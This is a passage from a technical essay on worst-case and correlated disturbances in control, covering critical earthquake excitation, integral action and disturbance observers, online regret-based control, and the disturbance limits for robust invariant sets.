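where a is the ground acceleration and h is the building's impulse response. Drenick limits the energy of the motion, ∫ a(τ)² dτ, to E². To find the worst motion, write any permitted a as the sum of two parts,

a(τ) = c · h(T − τ) + r(τ),

with c chosen so that the integral of r(τ) h(T − τ) is zero. The remainder r then has no effect on y(T), but it still uses energy, because the energies of the two parts add. The worst motion therefore has no remainder and spends all its energy on the other part:

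a(τ) = (E/N) · h(T − τ), where N² = ∫ h(τ)² dτ.

It is the impulse response run backwards in time, and it produces a deflection of E × N.

After a sudden jolt, a simple building sways at its natural frequency, and the swings shrink over time. The critical excitation shakes the ground at the same frequency, but its swings grow until the building reaches its greatest deflection, when the shaking stops. If damping is 5 percent of the level that would prevent swaying, the ground's swings grow by 37 percent each cycle. If the building also has a natural period of 2 seconds, the ground motion grows from a tenth of its final size to its full size in about 15 seconds.

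A different measure of damage can give a different worst motion. Takewaki reviews several measures in *Towards narrowing unexpected issues in future earthquakes*. Ahmadi (1979) used the structure's acceleration and found that the worst motion was a rectangular wave, similar to the switching disturbances that solve Bulgakov's problem. Westermo (1985) maximised the energy the ground feeds into the building. The worst ground acceleration was then proportional to the building's velocity, so an adversary could produce it by reacting to the building's motion.

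### Making the worst earthquake plausible

Drenick himself objected that the class of motions limited only by energy "is too large". It contains many motions unlike any on record. The critical excitation is often one of them, because it matches the building's frequency more precisely than real earthquakes usually do.

To fix this, Drenick and colleagues took a set of recorded earthquakes and allowed any weighted sum of them. From these sums they chose the one closest to the critical excitation, measured by the squared difference. Wang and co-authors, in a paper reprinted in Drenick's report, applied this method to two concrete chimneys 305 metres high, using twelve Californian records. They compared the deflection at the top with the effect of real earthquakes of the same energy:

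| Chimney and earthquake | Recorded motion | Closest sum of records | Critical excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, El Centro 1940 | 0.43 m | 0.95 m | 2.03 m |
| Uniform, Pacoima Dam 1971 | 0.68 m | 2.40 m | 5.10 m |
| Tapered, Pacoima Dam 1971 | 1.38 m | 3.85 m | 21.9 m |

The 21.9-metre figure comes from a linear model that leaves out cracking and collapse, so it does not predict how a real chimney would move. The sums of records give much more believable results, but they are not always the worst motions in their own class. On the uniform chimney, the Pacoima Dam record, one of the twelve records, produced a shear force at the base about 7 percent larger than the fitted sum did.

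Drenick's group applied the method to eight structures. The group rated two designs by a San Francisco firm as fully resistant to shaking of El Centro's intensity. It rated a building at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as inadequate, which agreed with the laboratory's own assessment. It also found that a pavilion of the Olive View Hospital could not survive such shaking. The pavilion had already collapsed in the 1971 earthquake, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

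Other researchers limited the spectrum of the ground motion. Takewaki credits Shinozuka (1970) with a narrower bound derived in the frequency domain, and describes a later version, the credible bound, which limits both the motion's total energy and its energy at any one frequency. The second limit comes from the highest peak in a recorded spectrum. The energy that enters a simple building is a weighted sum over frequencies, with the most weight near the building's natural frequency. The worst motion therefore has the maximum allowed energy at each frequency in a band around the natural frequency, and the band is just wide enough to account for all the allowed energy.

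For strong records such as the one from Kobe in 1995, the actual energy input was a nearly constant fraction of this bound over a wide range of building periods. The bound was much looser for the motion recorded at Shinjuku in Tokyo in 2011, because that motion was spread over many frequencies, while the bound allows for motion concentrated near one.

### The price of a wrong limit

Wang and co-authors calculated that the base of the tapered chimney, if designed to stay elastic, would need about 4,070 square centimetres of steel in cross-section for the El Centro record and 32,500 for the closest sum of records. The steel increased eightfold although the bending load only roughly doubled. If the chimney could deform permanently, the figures fell to 409 and 6,088. They considered the extra steel rather high but not beyond reason, and recommended the method for structures whose loss would be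 especially serious and for places with few reliable records.

Limits based on past records can also be too tight. During the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, a very tall building near Osaka Bay resonated with the ground for eight cycles, although it was far from the epicentre. Takewaki estimates the natural period of the ground there at 6.4 seconds. The deep soil acted as a filter that let through the frequency most harmful to the building, so the shaking came close to the kind of motion that had seemed implausible.

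The duration of such a motion matters as much as its frequency. Eight cycles of steady resonant shaking deflect a simple building with 5 percent damping about 9 times as far as a constant force of the same size would. With 1 percent damping, the factor is about 20 after eight cycles and approaches 50 if the shaking continues. Takewaki suggests that long shaking and low damping may explain the large response in Osaka, and cites reports that such motions can last more than ten minutes.

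The chimney study used records chosen partly for their short distance from the epicentre, around 25 to 30 kilometres. They were realistic for a nearby earthquake, but they excluded the long-lasting motions from distant earthquakes, like those that shook the Osaka tower. Takewaki concludes that recorded motions alone are not enough for design, and recommends the credible bound for nuclear plants, very tall buildings and hospitals, even though its safety margin is rather large.

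## What a controller gains when disturbances are predictable

The correlation that helps an adversary can also help the controller, because a disturbance as regular as the shaking in Osaka is easy to predict. If the controller can counteract a persistent disturbance, it can estimate the disturbance from its recent effects and cancel much of what comes next.

### Subtracting the last disturbance

With a control input added, the slow plant becomes

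x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

If the sensors measure the state exactly, the control law u(t) = −0.9 x(t) cancels the error carried over from the previous step and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). The error is then at most 1, whether or not the adversary has a rate limit.

The controller can do better by working out what the last disturbance was. It knows both states and its own action, so

w(t−1) = x(t) − 0.9 x(t−1) − u(t−1).

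If the controller also subtracts the previous disturbance, using u(t) = −0.9 x(t) − w(t−1), the error becomes w(t) − w(t−1). When the disturbance can change by at most 0.2 per step, the size of this error never exceeds 0.2. No control law can guarantee a smaller error, because the controller has to act before it knows whether the disturbance will rise or fall by 0.2.

When each push is an independent coin flip between +1 and −1, the same control law raises the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1.41. The error is zero when the new push equals the old one, which happens half the time, and is otherwise +2 or −2. The free adversary can keep the error's magnitude at 2 by reversing its push at every step.

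There are other ways to use the past. The controller can subtract only half of the last disturbance, or extrapolate the latest change by subtracting 2w(t−1) − w(t−2):

| What the controller subtracts | Rate-limited adversary (largest error) | Free adversary (largest error) | Coin flips (standard deviation) | Sticky coin (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the last disturbance | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
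| The last disturbance | 0.2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| An extrapolation | 0.4 | 4 | 2.45 | 0.65 |

Extrapolation would cancel a steady ramp completely, but an adversary can turn a rise of 0.2 into a fall of 0.2, which makes the error twice what it would be if the controller subtracted the last disturbance. For random pushes of equal variance, subtracting the last disturbance reduces the typical error only if the correlation between neighbouring steps is above 0.5. The sticky coin has a correlation of 0.9, so subtraction helps. The error is zero in 95 percent of steps, but it is 2 whenever the coin reverses.

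This is another case of the waterbed effect. Subtracting the last disturbance reduces the effect of disturbances with periods longer than six steps and increases the effect of faster ones.

### Integral action

Many industrial controllers cancel persistent disturbances without ever calculating them. Under the law above, each error is the difference between two neighbouring disturbances, so the errors since the start add up to the last disturbance. The same law can therefore be written as

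u(t) = −0.9 x(t) − [x(1) + x(2) + … + x(t)].

Engineers call the sum in brackets integral action, the "I" in PID control. PID combines terms proportional to the error, its sum over time and its latest change. *Introduction to Online Control* (Hazan and Singh, 2022) states that most medical ventilators still use PID.

A purely proportional law u = −kx can't fully cancel a constant disturbance. A disturbance of 1 leaves an error of 1/(k + 0.1), and k must stay below 1.9 for the loop to be stable, so the error always stays above 0.5. Integral action removes the error because the sum stops changing only when the error is zero. This works even if the model is somewhat wrong. If the plant's true factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the loop above is still stable and the error still goes to zero.

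### The internal model principle

Wonham and Bruce Francis developed the general rule behind integral action in the 1970s, and *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains it. When a controller receives only the error and has driven it to zero, its input carries no information about the disturbance. The controller must still cancel the disturbance exactly, so its own internal dynamics must generate the cancelling signal. Wonham proves that, during perfect regulation, these dynamics contain a faithful copy of the exosystem that generates the disturbance.

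According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the controller's copy of the disturbance dynamics is an integrator for constant disturbances and an oscillator for a sine wave of known frequency. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls integral control the theory's clearest success, because a controller needs a model of constant disturbances to cancel them, and that model is often enough.

Modeling the wrong disturbance can increase a controller's error. For example, suppose a disturbance repeats two pushes up and two pushes down, each of size 1. An integrator that subtracts the last push leaves errors that alternate between 0 and 2 in size. A controller with a model of the four-step cycle instead adds the push from two steps earlier, which cancels the current push because the direction reverses every two steps. Under a constant push of 1, however, the same controller has an error of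 2, compared with 1 if it did nothing.

A controller can include both models by subtracting w(t−1) − w(t−2) + w(t−3), which predicts constants and four-step cycles perfectly. Under coin flips, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and the free adversary can drive it to 4. According to Wonham, perfect regulation requires a more complex controller. In this plant, each added model also increases the error from disturbances that fit none of the models.

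The principle applies to signals that an exosystem generates exactly. A rate-limited adversary can make a new choice at every step, so an error of up to 0.2 remains.

### Disturbance observers, delay and sensor error

A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance as the difference between the plant's measured motion and the motion the model predicts. It usually smooths this estimate with a filter, then passes it to the controller to subtract. Subtracting the last disturbance, as above, amounts to using an observer without a filter.

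Measurement delay reduces the benefit of predicting disturbances. If measurements arrive one step late, the controller has to guess two disturbances. If it assumes that both equal the last one it could calculate, its largest error against the rate-limited adversary is 0.58, compared with 1.9 for a controller that assumes no disturbance. With a delay of four steps, the figures are 2.63 and 4.10. When coin flips determine the disturbances and the delay is one step, the standard deviation of the error is 2.33 for the controller that guesses and 1.35 for the one that assumes no disturbance.

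Sensor error affects the observer because it works with differences between readings. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to ε. Without cancellation, the largest error in the true state is 1 + 0.9ε. With an unfiltered observer, it is 0.2 + 2.8ε against the rate-limited adversary. With a filter that averages each new estimate equally with the previous filtered value, it is 0.4 + 1.8ε, because the filter reacts more slowly both to real changes and to false changes caused by sensor error.

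| Sensor error up to | No cancellation | Unfiltered observer | Filtered observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.84 |

When the sensors are accurate, the controller does best without a filter. As they get less accurate, filtering becomes worthwhile, and eventually the controller does better not to counteract the disturbance.

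### Forecasts from a statistical model

If the designer knows how a random disturbance is correlated over time, the controller can forecast it. *Stochastic Control under Correlated Disturbances*, by Farahvash and Tang, solves the linear-quadratic problem for Gaussian disturbances with any known covariance. The best control action is the usual feedback on the state plus a term calculated from the forecast of all future disturbances. The feedback gain is the same as for independent noise, so a designer can add this term to an existing controller.

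How much this helps is less clear from their examples. In a ten-step scalar example where every pair of disturbances has correlation 0.9, they report that forecasting cuts the cost from 17.04 to 5.48. But 17.04 is the usual controller's cost under independent noise, and the part of the disturbance that all ten steps share would by itself push any controller's cost above 8. The two figures therefore can't be the costs under correlated noise. In 10,000 simulated runs of a two-dimensional robot, forecasting reduced the average cost by only 5 percent, from 659 to 626. One likely reason is that the motors change the robot's velocity, while some disturbances move its position directly, so the motors can't cancel them immediately. The tested controller also appears to forecast only one step ahead.

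In these examples the controller can calculate every past disturbance exactly, but that isn't possible in all plants. If the motion depends on w², for instance, the controller can calculate the disturbance's magnitude from the state but not its sign. In *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, Leon and Kara (2026) study this harder case, in which the controller has to infer correlated noise from the states and its own actions. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the current and past noise, called a belief, and updates it after each observation. The state and the belief together form an augmented state.

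An exact belief depends on the whole history, which keeps growing. Leon and Kara ask how much performance the controller loses by using only the last N steps. They show that if the influence of past noise values on the next one fades exponentially, the expected gap between the exact belief and the finite-memory belief shrinks roughly as √N · ρ^√N, for some ρ below 1, and the loss in performance shrinks with it. They also show that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run cost of each action, converges to the best policy of the finite-memory model under suitable conditions.

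The theorem's conditions, however, exclude strongly persistent noise. For a coin that tends to repeat its last value, the theorem applies only if the probability of repeating is below 0.625. A short memory may still work well for the sticky coin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it because that coin repeats with probability 0.95.

### Learning from past disturbances

The designer often doesn't know whether the disturbance will persist. Hazan and Singh give the example of an outdoor drone, which would be slow and inefficient on a calm day if it were designed for the worst wind. Online nonstochastic control lets the controller adjust to disturbances as they occur, without a statistical model of them.

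Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, introduced a policy of the form

u(t) = −K x(t) + M₁ w(t−1) + M₂ w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

The matrix K is a fixed feedback law that keeps the plant stable, and the controller learns the matrices M. After each step, it calculates the last disturbance from the measured state, as in the example above. It then calculates what the total cost would have been if it had used the current M matrices all along, and adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers this cost.

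The policy is tractable to learn because the state is a linear function of the M matrices. A convex cost therefore stays convex in M, and small gradient steps lead towards the best setting. If the controller adjusted K instead, the state would depend on products of K with itself, and the cost could have several local minima.

Suppose the controller in the running example learns a single parameter c, between −1 and 1, and applies u(t) = −0.9 x(t) − c w(t−1), with the squared error as the cost. If every push is +1 or −1 and the adjustments to c shrink in proportion to 1/t, then c is the average of w(t) · w(t−1) so far, which is the measured autocorrelation at lag 1. For the fair coin, c approaches 0 and the controller stops subtracting the previous push. For the sticky coin, c approaches 0.9 and the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.44. If the push reverses at every step, c goes to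 −1 and the error disappears.

Learning also protects the controller from an adversary that exploits a fixed rule. A controller that always subtracts the last disturbance incurs a cost of 4 per step if the adversary reverses the disturbance at every step. If the controller learns c instead, each surprise moves c back towards zero, and the average cost approaches 1 when the adversary always pushes against the current value of c.

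### The regret bound and its assumptions

Hazan and Singh measure regret under the worst disturbance:

max over w of [ cost of the controller − cost of the best policy in a benchmark set ],

where both costs are sums over T steps and the best policy is chosen in hindsight. The controller of Agarwal and colleagues competes with the best fixed linear feedback law. If W bounds the disturbance and G controls how steeply the cost can rise, regret is at most a constant times GW²√T log(T). This holds even if an adversary picks the disturbances.

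The result assumes that the plant is linear and known, that the controller measures the full state and starts with a stabilising law, and that the costs are convex. Later work changes some of these assumptions. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduces the growth of regret to the logarithm of T when the costs are quadratic and known in advance. *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* shows that, for partially observed plants with strongly convex costs, arbitrary disturbances allow the same √T rate as random ones.

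If the plant is unknown but stable, Hazan and Singh first apply random control actions to identify it, then run the learning controller. Regret grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The identification step requires an adversary whose disturbances don't depend on the control actions. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues found that plants that are both unknown and changing over time are qualitatively harder than plants that are only one or the other.

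Regret is also limited when the adversary reacts to the state, because it evaluates each benchmark policy on the disturbances that actually occurred. Under another policy, the plant would have been in a different state and the adversary might have chosen different disturbances. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the benchmark policy would have achieved its calculated cost if the controller had used it.

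### Low regret with large errors

Regret compares total costs, so it can be low even when the error is large at a bad moment. In the one-parameter example, suppose the push stays at +1 for 1,000 steps and then reverses at every step for another 1,000. During the first half, c rises to 1 and the error falls to zero. When the reversals begin, the error jumps to 2, then declines to 1 as c returns to zero. The total cost is about 2,000. The best fixed c in hindsight, 0, also has a total cost of 2,000, so the regret is close to zero. Yet the error stays above 1.5 for about 333 steps, while the simple law u = −0.9x would have kept it at or below 1. Low regret therefore doesn't protect a plant that can't tolerate an error above 1.5.

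The best stabilising linear feedback law may also be a poor benchmark. Hebbar and Langbort (2025), in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, consider a plant without disturbances whose cost is lowest at a nonzero state. Every stabilising linear feedback law takes the plant to zero, so a controller can match the best of them and still do badly. They propose the best constant control action as the benchmark instead. Their algorithm updates a target state using the slope of the latest cost and applies the constant input that would hold the plant there. It doesn't need to calculate the disturbances, and its regret against the new benchmark also grows as √T. In their simulations it had a lower total cost than the method of Agarwal and colleagues.

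The stronger benchmark depends on the disturbance. On the slow plant, a constant action of −1 completely cancels a constant push of 1, which no proportional feedback law can do. When the pushes are coin flips, the best constant action is zero, which leaves the standard deviation at 2.29, while proportional feedback can reduce it to 1.

A plant's memory limits learning as well. Asgari and Neely (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Online Storage Control via Cumulative Policies*, study a store that keeps a fraction α of its contents at each step:

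x(t+1) = α x(t) − u(t) + w(t).

Here w is an arrival between 0 and 1, and the controller can't withdraw more than the store contains. The memory is τ = 1/(1 − α), or 10 steps for α = 0.9. When α is at least one half and the run is longer than the memory, the smallest achievable regret provably grows as √T · τ^(3/2). The upper bound for the proposed controller matches the lower bound for every controller, including randomised ones, up to a constant factor.

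Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the regret about 32-fold, partly because the store can hold ten times as much. Relative to the largest possible cost, regret shrinks as √(τ/T), so the controller learns little until the run length T is much longer than the memory τ. When the memory is at least as long as the run, regret grows as T², the same rate as the largest possible cost. The lower bound holds even with arrivals of only 0 or 1 and two benchmark policies, one that never withdraws anything and one that withdraws each arrival a step later.

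### Comparison with a controller that knows the future

A more demanding benchmark is the best sequence of actions chosen with full knowledge of the disturbances. Hazan and Singh note that, in general, no controller can make its regret against this benchmark grow more slowly than T. In the running example, regret grows at least in proportion to T because a controller that knew the coin flips in advance would have no error, while any other has an average squared error of at least 1 per step.

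Knowing some of the future disturbances quickly narrows the gap between a controller and one that knows them all. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) studies controllers that receive exact predictions of the next k disturbances. For a fixed k, regret against the fully informed controller still grows in proportion to T. If k grows with the logarithm of T, regret stays constant, even when an adversary chooses the disturbances. No controller can keep regret constant if k grows more slowly.

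Regret can also guide the design of a fixed controller. Goel (2022) argues that a controller designed for random noise or for the worst case may perform poorly under other kinds of disturbance. Regret-optimal control instead minimises the largest gap, for a given disturbance energy, between the controller's cost and the cost achieved by a controller that knows the disturbance in advance. Disturbances that cause a high cost even with this knowledge therefore have less influence on the design.

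The system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of x² + 90u² per step, shows how minimizing regret differs from H-infinity control. Under a constant disturbance of 1, even a controller given all disturbances in advance has a cost of 90 per step. The law u = −0.1x has a cost of 190, so its regret is 100. The H-infinity controller, u = −x, has a cost of 91 at every frequency. Its regret is only 1 under the constant disturbance, but it is almost 91 when the disturbance alternates between 1 and −1, because a controller given the disturbances in advance would then have a cost of only 0.25.

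Among laws of the form u = −kx, a gain near k = 0.18 gives the smallest maximum regret, about 49. Its cost is 12 under independent noise and 121 under a constant push. It keeps most of the protection against persistent disturbances and loses little performance under independent noise. A regret-optimal controller with memory could reduce the regret further.

### Testing the prediction errors

A controller that predicts the next measurement can also check whether its model of the disturbance is right. If the plant model is correct and the noise is independent, a Kalman filter's prediction errors are independent too. Engineers test this by calculating the autocorrelation of the errors at several lags. Over n steps of independent noise, each measured autocorrelation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. After 100 steps the standard deviation is 0.1, so the sticky coin's autocorrelation of 0.9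 is nine standard deviations from zero. A true autocorrelation of 0.1 takes about 400 steps to reach two standard deviations.

The test can be too slow. A constant push takes the slow plant past 9 in 22 steps, when the test's standard deviation is still 0.21. Lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. If an engineer checks 20 lags with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent.

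Each test also detects only certain patterns, and some kinds of dependence leave every pairwise correlation at zero, so passing a test is weak evidence that no adversary is present. A failed test doesn't identify the cause, since ordinary wind and an inaccurate plant model also produce correlated errors.

A controller can cause autocorrelation in its own errors. If it subtracts the last disturbance when the noise is independent over time, its errors have an autocorrelation of −0.5 at lag 1. An engineer who finds this value should suspect that the controller is subtracting too much.

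## When no controller can keep the system within its limits

Average cost is a poor measure for a car near the edge of the road or a power network with a permitted voltage band, because good performance later doesn't undo one large error. A designer then needs to know whether any controller can keep the state within fixed limits forever, and how large a disturbance it can withstand. Take the plant

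x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where the state must stay between −10 and 10 and the control action between −3 and 3. Left alone, the state grows by a fifth at each step. The controller measures the state exactly, but chooses u(t) before it knows w(t).

### Robust control invariant sets

A set of states is robust control invariant if, from every state in it, the controller has a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set for every permitted disturbance. If the system starts inside such a set, the controller can keep it there forever. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) recall a result by Bertsekas that also gives the converse: if the permitted region contains no such set, no controller can guarantee that the system stays within its limits forever, whatever state it starts in.

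The standard way to find the largest robust control invariant set works backwards. Let C₀ contain all permitted states. Then C₁ contains the states in C₀ from which some permitted action leads back into C₀ for every permitted disturbance, C₂ contains those from which some action leads into C₁ in the same way, and so on. The controller can guarantee that the system stays within its limits for k steps exactly when it starts in C_k. Each set lies inside the previous one, and under mild conditions they shrink towards the largest invariant set. If one of them is empty, no invariant set exists.

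In the example, suppose the disturbance has amplitude W and C_k runs from −c to c. The controller has to leave a margin of W on both sides, so C_k must be at least 2W wide. From a state x, the controller can bring 1.2x closer to zero by at most 3, so the next set extends to (c + 3 − W)/1.2 on each side, or to 10 if that is smaller. For W = 2, the successive limits are 10, 9.17, 8.47 and 7.89, approaching 5.

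After any finite number of steps, the computed bound is still slightly above 5, and an adversary can eventually force the state out from any start beyond 5, so stopping the recursion early gives a set that is too large. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) offers two remedies for linear plants. One method approximates the largest set from outside as closely as desired, but tolerates a small violation of the system's limits. The other finds a smaller set inside the largest one.

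The recursion assumes that the adversary can choose any disturbance in a fixed range at every step, regardless of the previous one. At each step, it therefore requires an action that works for every disturbance in that range. Because the state x does not include the previous disturbance, the recursion allows a disturbance of +2 to follow one of −2, even if the physical source could never change that fast.

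### The largest disturbance the example can withstand

For the range from −b to b to be invariant, the controller must be able to hold the state at its edge against a push outwards:

1.2b − 3 + W ≤ b, or b ≤ 15 − 5W.

The range must also be wide enough to contain the effect of an unforeseen push in either direction, so b ≥ W. Both conditions can hold only if W ≤ 15 − 5W, which gives W ≤ 2.5.

An invariant set exists only if the disturbance bound W is at most 2.5, which is the control limit of 3 divided by 1.2. Even if the controller aims for zero, the next disturbance can push the state to W, and the plant multiplies that by 1.2 before the controller can correct it. The controller can cancel the result only if 1.2W is at most 3. As W rises to 2.5, the largest invariant set shrinks gradually to the interval from −2.5 to 2.5. Above 2.5 there is no invariant set, and this abrupt change may surprise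 a designer who has seen the set shrink slowly.

### General limits for linear plants

Trodden and colleagues extend this calculation to linear plants with several state variables. They fix the shape of the disturbance set, scale it by α, and look for values of α beyond which no controller can keep the system within its limits. Their conditions use the plant's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which its natural patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step.

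For each positive real eigenvalue λ, they project the problem onto a matching direction, an eigenvector of the transposed plant matrix. Let X, U and D be how far the permitted states, the control's effect and the basic disturbance set extend in that direction. If the sets are symmetric and λX exceeds U, no controller exists when

α > U/(λD) for λ ≥ 1,

α > ((1 − λ)X + U)/D for λ < 1.

Only the second formula depends on the state limits. For the unstable example, the first formula gives 3/1.2 = 2.5 again, and doubling the permitted range of the state would not change this. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the second formula would give 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4, and doubling the range would raise this to 5. A wider range helps the controller when the plant is stable, because the plant's pull towards zero grows with the state's distance from zero. In an unstable plant, the outward push grows with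 that distance, so a wider range doesn't help against a free adversary.

The paper also bounds the disturbance that makes it impossible to guarantee k steps. For the unstable example, the bound is

(3 × 1.2^(k−1) − 1)/(1.2^k − 1).

This is 2.95 for k = 8 and 2.59 for k = 16. A free adversary with amplitude 3 can therefore force the state out within 8 steps from any start, while one with amplitude 2.6 may need 16 steps.

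Negative and complex eigenvalues need more care because the state alternates between directions or rotates. The critical size still depends mainly on the eigenvalues' magnitude and the control limits when they are unstable, and also on the size and shape of the permitted region when they are stable.

One numerical example has two state variables and eigenvalues of 1.2 and −1.5. The first state variable must stay within 5 of zero and the second within 2. The control action lies between −0.5 and 1, and each component of the disturbance lies between −α and α. The formula for the eigenvalue 1.2 shows that no controller can keep the state within its limits once α exceeds about 0.29, while the formula for −1.5 shows this only above 0.53. The eigenvalue 1.2 sets the tighter limit, although its instability grows more slowly, because the control has less effect in its direction.

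These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a disturbance below the bound may still be too large for any controller. In this example, the control is twice as strong in one direction as in the other, and the formula uses the stronger direction. Repeating the scalar calculation with both directions lowers the bound from 0.29 to about 0.21. Trodden and colleagues likewise found their bounds tight in some numerical tests and conservative in others.

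### Leaning against a slow push

A disturbance that changes very slowly leaves the controller time to prepare. If the push stays constant at w, the scalar plant can stay at a fixed state x only if

0.2x + w + u = 0, or |0.2x + w| ≤ 3.

The best place to resist a positive push is x = −10, where the instability moves the state down by 2 per step. Together with the maximum control of 3, this balances a push of 5. The best place to resist a negative push of 5 is x = 10. No controller can withstand a constant push above 5, so making the disturbance change more slowly can't raise the largest push a controller can withstand above 5.

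To approach 5 in both directions, the controller has to move the state across the permitted range as the push changes sign. Its action also has to depend on the push. At x = −8, it needs an action of −2.4 to hold the state against a push of +4, but with no push the same action would send the state to −12. A rule based only on the current state would give the same action in both cases. But the controller can calculate the last push from the last two states and its own action, as in the disturbance-observer example.

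Suppose the push can change by at most R per step and the controller knows only the last one. When the last push was W − R, the next may lie anywhere between W − 2R and W. The controller must choose an action that leaves the state at or below 15 − 5W if the push rises to W, because from a higher state it could never stop a constant push of W. The same action must leave the state at or above −10 if the push falls to W − 2R. The two requirements are compatible only if

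25 − 5W ≥ 2R, or W ≤ 5 − 0.4R.

For rate limits up to 0.4, the backward recursion on the augmented state confirms that this condition is also sufficient. With R = 0.2, the controller can withstand a disturbance amplitude of 4.92, almost twice what it can withstand from a free adversary.

Whether a controller can keep the state within its limits also depends on where the state starts. If the push is initially zero, the state can start anywhere within 9 of zero. If the push is already at +4.92, the state must start between −10 and −9.6. All these figures assume an exact model and exact measurements, and near the limit even a small error could take the state outside it.

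The gain from slow changes depends on the plant being unstable:

| Plant's factor | State limit | Free adversary | Very slow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 2.5 | 7 |

A rate limit makes no difference for the stable plant because the worst disturbance is a constant push. When the plant is unstable, an adversary without a rate limit gains an advantage by changing the disturbance unexpectedly, and the limit removes that advantage.

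Persistence doesn't help the controller if the disturbance can change at any rate. Suppose the disturbance stays at +W for a long time, then jumps to −W at an unforeseen moment and stays there. Before the jump, the controller has to keep the state at or below 15 − 5W. Afterwards, the state must be at or above −(15 − 5W), but the jump has moved it down by 2W compared with what the controller expected. The controller can meet both requirements only if W is at most 2.5, which is the same limit as for a disturbance that can vary freely between −W and +W.

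Designers can use the same idea when a changing parameter alters the plant. *Parameter-Dependent Robust Control Invariant Sets for LPV Systems with Bounded Parameter-Variation Rate* (Mulagaleti, Mejari and Bemporad, 2023) studies plants whose equations depend on a parameter that the controller measures before acting. The paper gives each parameter value its own invariant set, whereas designers commonly treat the parameter as an arbitrary disturbance and look for one set that works for all values. From a state in the current set, the controller must reach a point that belongs to the sets for all parameter values possible at the next step. A tighter limit on how fast the parameter can change leaves fewer such values, which makes the condition easier to meet. An ordinary additive disturbance can still change freely at every step.

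### Seeing the push before it arrives

Measuring the disturbance before acting can also remove surprise, even if the adversary has no rate limit. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) defines invariance separately for disturbances that the controller can and cannot measure before it acts. In the scalar example, measuring the current push first raises the limit from 2.5 to 3, because the controller can hold the state at zero by cancelling each push.

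If the controller also knows the following push, the limit rises to 3.6. Before a push w arrives, the controller moves the state to −w/1.2. The plant multiplies this by 1.2, which cancels w, so the controller can use its whole action to prepare for the next push. That never takes an action larger than 3.6/1.2 = 3.

*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) solves this scalar problem for any number of known pushes, provided the state limits are wide enough. A controller that knows p pushes, including the current one, can withstand pushes of up to 3 × 1.2^(p−1). For three known pushes this is 4.32, and the controller can keep the state within 6.6 of zero. With more than three, the state limit of 10 matters, because the controller cannot withstand a constant push above 5 however many pushes it knows in advance.

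In the same paper, Liu and Ozay simulate a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with the curvature of the road as the disturbance. The controller kept the car in its lane when it was given the next five values of the disturbance, but without them the car left the lane at the second step. They deliberately chose a starting state outside the largest invariant set for a controller without preview, so the simulation illustrates the benefit of preview but doesn't show how often it would matter on real roads.

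*Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2023) proves that for linear plants, under some conditions on the limits, the remaining benefit of a longer preview shrinks exponentially as the preview lengthens. For example, if the scalar plant has a state limit of 25 and faces pushes of up to 2, a controller without preview can start within 5 of zero. If the known pushes are favourable, it can start up to 15.4 from zero with four of them known and up to 20.3 with eight. This distance approaches 25 as the preview lengthens but never reaches it.

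### How long independent noise takes

Over a long enough run, independent noise will produce almost any sequence. Suppose a coin flip decides the sign of a push of 2.6 at each step. Whatever the controller does, each flip has a one in two chance of matching the sign a free adversary would choose, so the flips match for 16 steps in a row with probability 1 in 65,536. Since this applies to every block of 16 steps, the state will eventually leave its limits under any controller that can't foresee the flips, after an average of at most about a million steps.

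A simple controller brings the state as close to zero as it can at each step. Starting from zero, it gives these results:

| Amplitude | Free adversary forces an exit within | Average time to exit under coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | never | never |
| 2.6 | 16 steps | about 90,000 steps |
| 3 | 8 steps | about 370 steps |
| 4 | 4 steps | about 22 steps |

At 30 steps per second, 90,000 steps take 50 minutes. That may be long enough for a drone on a short flight, but not for a power network. Just above the critical amplitude, the free adversary's limit is a poor guide to how soon noise will cause a failure. That limit matters more for equipment that has to run indefinitely.

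Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general form of this connection for a plant with a fixed controller. They assume continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded permitted region, and independent noise that stays within a known bounded set and has some chance of landing near every point of it. Then, from some starting state, the system has a positive probability of staying within its limits forever if and only if the permitted region contains a set that the state cannot leave under any sequence of disturbances in the noise's range. Without such a set, the state is certain to leave the permitted region eventually, however unlikely a harmful sequence is.

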